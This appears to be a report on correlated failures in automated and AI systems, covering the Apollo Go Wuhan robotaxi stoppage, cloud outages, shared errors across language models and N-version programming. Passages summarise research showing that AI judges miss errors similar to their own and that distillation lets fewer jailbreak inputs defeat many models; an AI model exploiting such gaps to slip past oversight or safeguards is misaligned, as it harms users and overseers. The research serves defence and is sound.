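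Baidu did not immediately respond to Reuters about the Wuhan stoppage, according to the version of the story on GDN Online. In May its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that Apollo Go had met "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", but the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026) does not directly mention the stoppage. By early September the company had not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

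### Apollo Go: the case for a lost connection

Press reports generally blame a lost connection. The hundred-day review states that the cars made a minimal-risk stop because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, but it cites no source. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) also treats the incident as an example of the risks of a fleet depending on centralised cloud systems.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) provides some independent support for a network failure as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, considered a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's systems more likely than a fault in the driving software. Wang also interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a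 "network issue". Another passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, but customer service told them it was a network problem.

Lu says the car moved off the main carriageway after its emergency call system responded. If Lu remembers this correctly, the car could still steer and drive but lacked an instruction or permission from outside.

None of this evidence distinguishes a broken link from a crashed server, because a car would lose contact in either case. A faulty update sent to many cars at once could also have caused a sudden, simultaneous stop. A flaw that the driving model had learned is a less likely explanation, because it would have to appear within a short time in dozens of cars on different roads, despite differences in weather, lights and traffic.

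Human support then failed some passengers too. Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered, and the 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Another passenger reported calling more than 20 times before getting an answer, while a third got through in seconds. As in San Francisco, passengers all needed help at the same time. If the connection failed first, support staff also could not see or direct the cars.

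The designers may have intended each car to stop when it lost contact. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports the view of Chinese media that a safe stop can be the right response for one car but a hazard for the city when dozens of cars do it together. Stopping in this way was not very safe even for one car. Some cars halted in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stationary taxis. Lu could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the traffic. Zhu thought the cars should have been able to pull over to the roadside. China has since drafted a standard that would require automated cars to handle such a loss of contact by themselves.

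### Why the taxis stayed away for months

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April. It also stopped in other cities, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026). By late June it was running again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing or Hefei.

Reports about service in Wuhan are hard to reconcile. In early August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could book cars in three districts, but FintecDaily found that users in one of those districts waited a long time without getting a car. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that, according to city officials, Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a commercial return in stages. The August rides may have been a limited trial. Wuhan still did not have its full service back almost eight months after an incident that trapped passengers for up to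 two hours.

The incident also affected companies whose cars had not stopped. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for cars that drive without a human ready to take over. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) names Pony AI and WeRide among the companies affected. They could keep running their existing fleets but could not add cars or enter new cities. The regulator saw the same danger in all the companies, even though their technology was separate.

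### How these outages differ from the port attacks

| Case | Trigger | Why it affected many sites or machines | How fast | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A change in database permissions | The company sent the resulting file to every machine | Minutes | About 3 hours for most services, under 6 for all |
| Waymo | A power cut across much of the city | All the cars relied on the same support staff | Built up during the power cut | Service resumed the next day |
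| Apollo Go | Unconfirmed, reportedly a lost cloud connection | The cars reportedly relied on the same cloud service | Sudden | Months, partly for regulatory reasons |
| Maersk, 2017 | A malicious software update | Stolen administrator credentials worked across the company | About 7 minutes | 5 weeks for core IT |
| Transnet, December 2026 | Malicious software in Navis | The company took the shared program offline | As soon as Transnet disconnected it | 70% of capacity after 4 days |

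Cloudflare's file and NotPetya both spread too fast for people to intervene. NotPetya needed a stolen login, but Cloudflare sent out its file through a system it had built for that purpose. Stricter limits on administrator rights would not have stopped the file, because every machine was supposed to accept it. An operator of an AI system therefore has to guard against its own faulty updates as well as intruders.

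The San Francisco outage has no close parallel among the port attacks, because the power cut put the cars in the same difficulty at the same time without anything having to travel through Waymo's network. Dividing the network would have helped only if each part had enough support staff of its own. An automated port could have a similar problem if a storm or a power cut made all its cranes call one control room.

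Recovery depends largely on whether the failure destroys what the operator needs to restart. Cloudflare's machines were intact, and the company had an earlier version of the file. Once engineers were confident of the cause, they restored most of the service in 53 minutes. Maersk, by contrast, had to rebuild a wiped network.

An attacker also makes it harder to know when a repair is complete, because the attacker can hide and try again. Transnet's failed restart in December 2026 is an example. Cloudflare was dealing with a faulty file rather than an attacker, so once it had stopped producing bad files, it could be fairly sure that a good one would work.

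AI outages may not generally be short. Cloudflare could roll back its file because an earlier version from the same day worked. If a model has learned a mistake from its training data, the previous version may contain the same mistake, and the operator might have to retrain the model before restarting it safely. Apollo Go also shows that a service can remain unavailable long after its machines work again. The ports reopened as soon as their systems allowed because their countries needed the cargo, whereas officials could wait to restore Apollo Go because Wuhan residents could take ordinary taxis. A regulator who doubted the AI in a country's main port would have a harder choice, especially if the port no longer employed enough people to run it by hand.

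A terminal outage mainly harms the people who need its cargo, whereas a taxi that stops on an elevated road endangers its passenger and everyone behind it. The harm from a simultaneous stop therefore depends on where the machines are as well as how many stop.

No trained model made the same wrong decision everywhere in any of the three outages. Waymo's cars all tended to ask for help, and each request was reasonable, but the number of requests caused the trouble. The evidence about Apollo Go suggests that the connection failed, but no investigation has been published, so the software can't be ruled out as the cause.

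The nearest example is Cloudflare's older proxy, which gave every request the same wrong score. The score was zero because the bad file had prevented the software from calculating a proper one, not because of anything the model had learned. But it suggests how such a failure would look from outside. The crashes on the newer proxy produced error pages, and an automated test raised the alarm within minutes. The older proxy produced no errors, and its machines kept running normally while customers' rules blocked real people.

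## Whether different AI models fail on the same inputs

Running a different AI model at each terminal helps only if the models make different mistakes. None of the known outages tests this, and the evidence comes mostly from researchers who gave many language models the same questions and compared their errors. Models from different companies fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent, and switching supplier usually reduces the overlap only a little. It is less clear how much of the overlap comes from shared flaws and how much from questions that are hard for any model.

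### Why models from different companies err alike

Companies train language models largely on the same public internet text. If that text repeats a false claim or rarely covers some situation, models from several companies can end up with the same flaw. Nearly all the models also share a design, called the transformer, and developers then adjust them using human ratings of their answers, which may teach them similar habits. Spiro (2026) suggests all these causes in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* but does not test which matters most.

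A more direct cause is *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on outputs from its R1 model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that users have trained open models from five developers on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude.

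Buyers cannot always tell when two AI models are linked. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Different models can also fail together because the input is hard. If fog hides a container number from the camera, no model can read it from the image. Adding a different model can correct a quirk that copies of one model share, but it does not solve this problem.

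### How to measure shared errors

Suppose two models each classify the same 1,000 containers into four types, and each gets 900 right. Even if their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the containers and both are wrong on 1%, so their raw agreement, counted as both right or both wrong, is 82%. If they are both wrong on 55 containers instead of 10, with the same individual accuracy, raw agreement rises only to 91%, but joint failures are five and a half times as common.

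*Error consistency* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A value of zero means the models' errors are independent, and one means they are identical. The ordinary correlation between the errors, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, is also 0.5 here. The two measures are always equal when the models are equally accurate.

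With this correlation, when one of the two models is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. For models that rarely err, this probability is almost equal to the correlation, so the correlation plays the same role as beta in the beta-factor model.

Error consistency ignores whether two wrong answers are the same. When two models give different answers, at least one must be wrong, but when they give the same wrong answer, their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. Their measure does not include how often both models are wrong.

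*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a measure called CAPA. The measure uses the probability each model assigns to each answer and corrects for how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If the models in the example choose the same wrong type for 33 of the 55 containers, they give the same answer on 88.8% of all containers. Independent models would agree on 81.3%, so CAPA is (0.888 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.40.

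| Measure | Independent errors | Overlapping errors | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 82% | 91% | High for any two accurate models |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.5 | Ignores whether the wrong answers match |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 33% | 60% | Ignores how often both are wrong |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.40 | Mixes joint errors and matching answers in one number |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% | Rises whenever the models become less accurate |

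*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail at once, so comparing models in pairs is not enough to assess the risk across ten terminals. Suppose three models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 containers, and each pair is wrong together on 30. The pairwise correlation is 0.22 whether all three models are wrong on the same 30 containers or each pair shares a different 30, but the chance that all three fail is 3% in the first case and zero in the second.

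None of these measures can be used to distinguish failures caused by a shared flaw from failures caused by a hard input. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which affects nearly all the results below.

### Two large comparisons of language models

Kim and colleagues took 349 models' published answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of these ratings with ratings the researchers made themselves.

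When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Almost every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

Having the same developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. In the résumé test, the effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from zero. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 13 points on Helm and about 5 on Hugging Face.

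The chance rates assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of a good exam question. A weak model may guess at random, while a strong one errs mainly when a wrong option is very plausible, and other strong models tend to choose that option too. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, because every model that gives the correct answer is marked as making the same error. Some of the link between accuracy and shared errors may therefore come from the questions rather than the models.

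Goel and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not seem to be the main reason, though Goel and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Including models with a different internal design, called Mamba, did not seem to break the trend.

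They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after correcting for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, one Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. An operator who uses a second AI model to approve the first one's instructions should expect it to miss some of the same errors.

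### Newer models

Both of those studies date from 2025 and cover older models. In June 2026, Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. If their errors were independent, this would practically never happen. Even a calculation that used the measured correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%, so an operator who extrapolates from pairs may seriously underestimate the risk that every model fails at once.

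Chen's figure rests on only seventeen problems, so a few faulty answer keys would change it noticeably. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. But all the models also failed on the same 7.9% of a set of programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, and on the same 12.7% of a set of graduate science questions asked without answer options. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because when dozens of models do not know an answer, at least one will probably guess it.

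*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly language models' errors were correlated when they judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as Google's Gemini models had with each other. The correlation between leading models and weaker ones with freely downloadable weights was only 0.07. An operator could therefore make errors less correlated by pairing a leading model with a weaker one, but the weaker model would also make more errors.

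*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by small models. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. The practical meaning of such a figure comes from a standard formula. The average of N estimates whose errors have correlation r is only as reliable as the average of

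N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With r = 0.59, thirty models are worth about 1.65. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong, and removing them made little difference, so a bad key was not the main cause here.

| Source | Task | Correlation between suppliers or families | Correlation within one supplier or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.46 | 0.53 |
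| Chen | Harder multiple-choice questions | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging answers, leading models | 0.42 | 0.40 (Gemini) |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Numerical estimates | 0.59 | No clear difference |

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, even though these were the two most accurate models tested. The errors of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be as high as 0.36. Still, the result suggests that some pairs of strong models differ much more than others, so an operator should measure the pair it intends to use.

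### Simulated trading

The trading study in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) is closer to operating decisions because the models had to act on changing conditions. Seven models from four companies received the same 64 market scenarios and chose how much to buy or sell. Some agreement is expected, since a sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's true value. Ross and colleagues therefore removed the part of each model's behaviour that followed from the gap between price and value, then measured the correlation between models in what remained.

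Across the 21 pairs of models, pairs that scored higher on general ability tests had more similar leftover behaviour. Ability and having the same provider together explained 47% to 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test, but sharing a provider had no significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

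Their evidence about providers is weak. With seven models from four companies, only about three of the 21 pairs can share a provider, far too few to rule out a substantial effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the finding about ability is less certain than its statistics suggest. The larger datasets of Kim and colleagues and of Chen show a small provider effect.

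In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues put one model at a time into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. They then gave all the AI traders comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of AI traders alone, the price ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders. Two Anthropic models and one Google model were all vulnerable, so mixing these suppliers would not have prevented the failure. Terminals that share a data feed face a similar danger if their models cannot check it independently.

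### Forecasting errors

In May 2026, Spiro compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

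That description goes too far, because the measure itself creates correlation. Two forecasters who cannot predict the outcomes and answer 50% to every question share no bias, but their errors are perfectly correlated because both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time. The correlation of 0.77 therefore cannot be used as an estimate of beta. Better evidence of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes" on average. The human forecasters on the site were also much more accurate, so at least some of the models' common error was avoidable, although the humans could follow the news while a question was open.

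Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, which matters for any operator who relies on staff to catch an AI system's mistakes. The Metaculus community's forecasts did not shift detectably towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, once Spiro allowed for both the community and the models moving towards the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and practised forecasters are probably harder to sway than staff in a busy control room.

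### Weaknesses that an attacker can use

Average correlations describe ordinary inputs, but an attacker will look for inputs that defeat as many models as possible. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a measure for this case, called *systemic adversarial robustness*. It is the smallest number of different hostile inputs that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models. The value is 0.1 if one input defeats all ten models in a pool, and 1 if each model needs its own input.

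An attacker can need fewer inputs to defeat most of a group of models even when no single model has become easier to attack. In one experiment, 20 image classifiers learned from labels produced by the same teacher model. Afterwards, an attacker needed noticeably fewer inputs to defeat 85% of them, although each classifier on its own was about as vulnerable as before.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then tested language models before and after distillation, using inputs meant to make them produce harmful text. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model in the pool.

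| Pool | Before distillation | After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Distillation thus makes models from different developers vulnerable to more of the same attacks. Part of the decline may come from the extra training weakening each model's safeguards. In a pool of ten small models, individual resistance fell by 5.3% and the systemic measure by 15.0%, so weaker safeguards probably do not explain all of it. The true numbers of inputs needed could also be lower than those in the table, because the search may miss a smaller set that would work. Still, the eight models required nearly four inputs on average, so using different models gave some protection even after they had learned from the same teachers.

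### What several models can learn from one dataset

According to the main theorem in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, November 2026), a developer with only one dataset can, under certain conditions, produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input.

Let q be the probability that a single training run produces a model that is wrong on a particular input. The training method must also be *replicable* on that input. This means that if the developer keeps the method's internal random choices fixed and trains on fresh data from the same source, the answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. The developer trains k models on one dataset, with new random choices each time. Then, for a fraction of at least 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

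probability that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three models, the bound is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the bound may fail for up to 10% of datasets, and with one of those datasets all three models could be wrong together. A single model is wrong only 5% of the time, so in this example the theorem does not guarantee that three models are safer than one. Lowering ρ to 0.01% reduces the 10% to 1%, but the general method that Cohen and colleagues cite needs data in proportion to 1/ρ³, so it would need a million times as much. They consider it more practical in most cases to give each model its own share of the data.

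The theorem assumes that the task is a yes-or-no classification with a fixed correct answer, that the data are independent samples from the conditions in which the models will work, and that q is below one half. Port control violates several of these assumptions because scheduling has many possible answers, conditions change, and one day's traffic affects the next.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that retraining on a dataset cannot in general supply information about a rare situation if the dataset contains no example of it. All the models may fail in that situation. Suppose one record in 10,000 describes a particular kind of dangerous cargo. A dataset of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example, and a dataset of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance.

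For rare events, pooling data across terminals is better than training on separate datasets. Suppose a type of cargo appears in one of every 10,000 records on average. If ten terminals each train on their own 10,000 records, each has a 37% chance of having no example of that cargo. If they pool their records, the chance falls to about 0.005%. Separate data would still help with other kinds of error.

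Many developers adapt a large pretrained model to their task, and systems that share a starting model are more likely to fail together. Suppose 90% of starting models lead to a 1% error rate on some input and the other 10% lead to a 50% error rate. Three systems with separate starting models are then all wrong with probability 0.02%. If they share one, the probability is 1.25%, about 60 times as high, even though each system's average accuracy is the same.

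### How far the evidence reaches physical control

Few studies compare the failures of AI systems that move things. The most relevant, *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), tested control of a simulated two-armed robot in 510 trials of 26 tasks, such as loading a dishwasher. In two of its set-ups, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directed the work and could hand over movements to a second model, different in each set-up, that had learned from robot demonstrations.

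One set-up failed in 241 trials and the other in 226, and both failed in 164. If failures were independent, about 107 joint failures would be expected. The correlation is 0.45, close to the figures for language models. But some tasks were much harder than others, and a calculation that assumes independence only within each task predicts about 168 joint failures. Differences in difficulty between tasks therefore account for all of the extra joint failures.

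A correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 therefore does not necessarily indicate a common flaw. Experiments on independently written conventional software had raised the same problem decades earlier. Hard tasks still cause joint failures, but a terminal operator can manage these more easily if it knows in advance which tasks are hard. The comparison is limited because both set-ups used the same GPT-6 Astra model and would have stopped together if it had gone offline.

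Robot models can also fail differently after similar training. In Yao and colleagues' study, one of the two second models completed a shopping task in 60% of trials when working alone, and the other never completed it, although both had learned from the benchmark's demonstrations. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes six control models trained on the same data. One missed the bowl nine times when reaching for it, while three never missed.

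Automated vehicles and cranes also depend on recognising what their cameras see. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports error correlations close to 0.60 for even the most diverse neural networks it tested. If two systems each miss 1% of obstacles and their errors are that correlated, both will miss the same obstacle about 0.6% of the time, 60 times the rate for independent systems. The test images were far simpler than a working yard, and newer networks may behave differently. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability measures for groups of systems that locate objects, which is closer to what a vehicle must do.

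In the ten-terminal example, if β were 40% instead of 10%, with p still at 1%, ten different systems would have an expected yearly loss of 0.004 × 100 + 10 × 0.006 × 1 = 0.46 times L(1). A shared system would then be better if q were below 0.46%, or nearly p/2, compared with a threshold of p/10 for fully independent systems. Overlapping errors thus weaken the case for paying for ten different systems.

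However, 40% is not a suitable estimate for operators to use. Wrong answers to exam questions are different from terminal outages, and many causes of outages, such as a failed login service, have nothing to do with what a model has learned. The beta-factor model also assumes that shared errors affect every terminal at once. They may not, and pairwise correlations cannot show whether they do.

The results for language models apply most directly to systems that use such a model to plan or give instructions, as the robot in Yao and colleagues' study did. They apply less to a crane controller trained only on one port's records, because it shares much less training data with competing controllers. But two suppliers may have adapted the same pretrained vision model, so an operator should ask which pretrained model each system uses as well as which company supplies it.

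Operators can measure how often models fail together on their own systems by replaying the same recorded days through each candidate model and counting the decisions that all of them get wrong. Joint failures may be rare, so this takes a long record. If all the models fail on one decision in 10,000, 200,000 decisions will contain only about 20 examples.

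## What using different systems achieves, and what it costs

An operator can give each terminal a different system, which limits how many terminals stop at once. Or it can put two different systems in the same terminal, so that one checks the other or takes over from it, in the hope that the terminal never stops.

Using different systems at different terminals and installing two systems at one terminal need separate evidence. Durban Gateway Terminal kept working in December 2026 because it had its own system, but that does not show that a second system at Pier 1 could have taken over from Navis. If all the terminals in the ten-terminal example install the same pair of systems, each will stop less often, but a fault that disables both systems will still stop all ten.

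### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams each write their own version of a program without consulting each other, all the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. Engineers who calculated the benefit usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the classic experiment on using several systems at one site, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

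Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, then ran a million more. A separate program that had already run several million tests supplied the correct answers.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 702 of the million tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the versions had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

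In their published counts, two versions picked at random both failed on 13 tests in a million, on average. If versions failed independently, as was usually assumed, the figure would have been about 0.36, so joint failures were some 36 times as common as expected. A second version would still have helped, because a pair failed together 54 times less often than a single version failed.

Some of the shared mistakes, including some made by students at different universities, came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision they had to use. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. That oversight made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first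 version also failed.

Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the longest version had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean the method fails. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it.

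Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three software versions that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. They knew of no controlled experiment in which several versions did worse than one on average. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so an operator cannot infer from the average that its own combination is reliable.

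### Why independent work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Let θ be the chance that a given input makes a randomly chosen version of the program fail. θ is near zero for easy inputs and high for hard ones.

If two teams work independently, a given input defeats both versions with probability θ². An operator does not know which input will come next, so the relevant figure is the average of θ² over all inputs:

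E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second, the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is implausible for any real task. If one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to have failed too.

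Suppose 1% of inputs each have a 50% chance of making any given version fail, and the rest each have a 0.01% chance. A single version then fails on 0.51% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.0026% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, about 96 times as high. When one version fails, the other also fails 49% of the time.

The model also shows that majority voting can fail to help on hard inputs. In this example, a vote among three versions fails on 0.50% of inputs, hardly better than a single version's 0.51%, because the majority is wrong half the time on the hard inputs. Adding more voters does not change that. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, a vote among three would get 64.8% of those inputs wrong, which is worse than using a single version. Every language model that researchers tested failed on some of the same mathematics and programming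 problems, so no vote among those models could have helped on those problems.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. An operator can require the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, so that each method has its own hard inputs. For methods A and B, the chance that both versions fail becomes

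E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

The table continues the example, in which version A fails on 0.51% of inputs.

| Second version | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
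|---|---|---|
| Same method, same hard inputs | 0.25% | 96 times as high |
| Different method, half the hard inputs in common | 0.125% | 48 times as high |
| Different method, no hard inputs in common | 0.0001% | About 26 times lower |
| Crude method, wrong on 30% of inputs regardless of difficulty | 0.15% | Equal |

Nearly all the joint failures come from inputs that are hard for both methods, so removing half of that overlap only halves the joint failures. The large improvement comes only if the overlap almost disappears, and nobody should count on that. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 versions, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors.

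The crude method in the last row is wrong about 60 times as often as version A. Pairing A with it still works better than pairing A with a second version built the same way as A, because the crude method's mistakes are unrelated to A's. But if the crude method were wrong on more than 49% of inputs, the second version would be the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues warn that developers seldom know enough about their methods' weaknesses to make this comparison in advance.

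### A second AI model or a simpler controller

The obvious second system for a terminal under AI control is a model from another company. That protects the terminal if the first company has an outage, withdraws its service or sends out a bad update. It offers less protection against inputs that the first model misjudges, because leading language models from different companies have strongly correlated errors.

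A controller without machine learning is more likely to have different weaknesses. It might assign containers to yard slots by fixed rules, or block any crane movement that would exceed a set speed or enter an area where a sensor detects a person. It will often plan badly, but it does not depend on training data, so an unfamiliar type of container will not necessarily cause the errors it causes in a model.

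Such a controller suits some jobs but not others. Suppose a terminal handles 100 containers an hour, makes one decision for each, and stops to investigate whenever its two controllers disagree. Two versions built by the same method in the example would disagree on 0.52% of decisions, or about once every two hours. Version A and the crude controller would disagree 30 times an hour, which would make the terminal unworkable. The crude controller could still take over when the AI is plainly offline, or veto only the movements that its rules identify as dangerous.

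Littlewood and colleagues describe vetoes of this kind, in which a separate program keeps commands within a safe range. They argue that the same question applies to this program as to a second full version: how likely is it to fail at the same moment as the software it guards? If the AI and the safety program both rely on one camera, dirt on the lens can make both fail. Aircraft designers reduce this risk by fitting instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. A yard vehicle could similarly combine a camera with a laser scanner, though the two programs could still share a mistake in how they interpret the sensor data.

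Comparing two controllers can also prevent accidents without preventing outages. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed. These designs are sensible because the aircraft can land without the system and a stopped train is fairly safe. A port operator who copies them will have fewer wrong movements but more stops. Different versions can also fail from the same cause, as when one bad file made both versions of Cloudflare's proxy fail, though in different ways.

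### Two providers on one cloud

A second model provider may be less independent of the first than its separate contract suggests. The table assumes that each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time because of its own faults, and that each cloud company is unavailable 0.1% of the time. It shows how long a terminal that needs at least one working model would have none.

| Arrangement | Time without a model, per year |
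|---|---|
| One provider | About 53 hours |
| Two providers on the same cloud | About 9 hours |
| Two providers on different clouds | About 19 minutes |

The figures are invented, but with any similar figures, most of the remaining downtime with a single cloud comes from the cloud itself. A third provider on that cloud would therefore barely help, as in the beta-factor model. The same applies to a shared login service, or to a single program in the terminal that passes requests to whichever model is available.

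Operators can avoid this by having the supplier run on several clouds. Form3, a British payments technology company, says it runs its services across several cloud providers at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). An operator that buys two models should ask each supplier where its service runs and whether the service can move to another cloud if that one fails.

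### Varying the rules instead of the models

Using different models does not help if the software around them makes every site react the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, examined this problem in a simulated stock market where AI agents manage clients' savings. Each agent combines an AI model's assessment of the market with automatic rules for limiting losses.

Kohli measured how much the agents' own trading moved the whole market over five days in the worst 1% of cases, then tried several ways to reduce this effect. The agents held 5% of the market in these runs.

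| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | No detectable change |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | No detectable change at low levels, 12% worse at the highest |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% lower |
| A cap on the agents' trading when it surges | 35% lower |
| Different risk rules for different clients | 52% lower |
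| Slower trades, a cap and varied rules together | 63% lower |

Using more providers made no difference because the models mostly led agents to sell one share and buy another. Selling across the whole market came from the loss-limiting rules, which made many agents cut their holdings when prices became volatile. These agents all measured volatility in the same way, so they sold at the same moment. Varying the rules spread out their sales at no measurable cost to clients.

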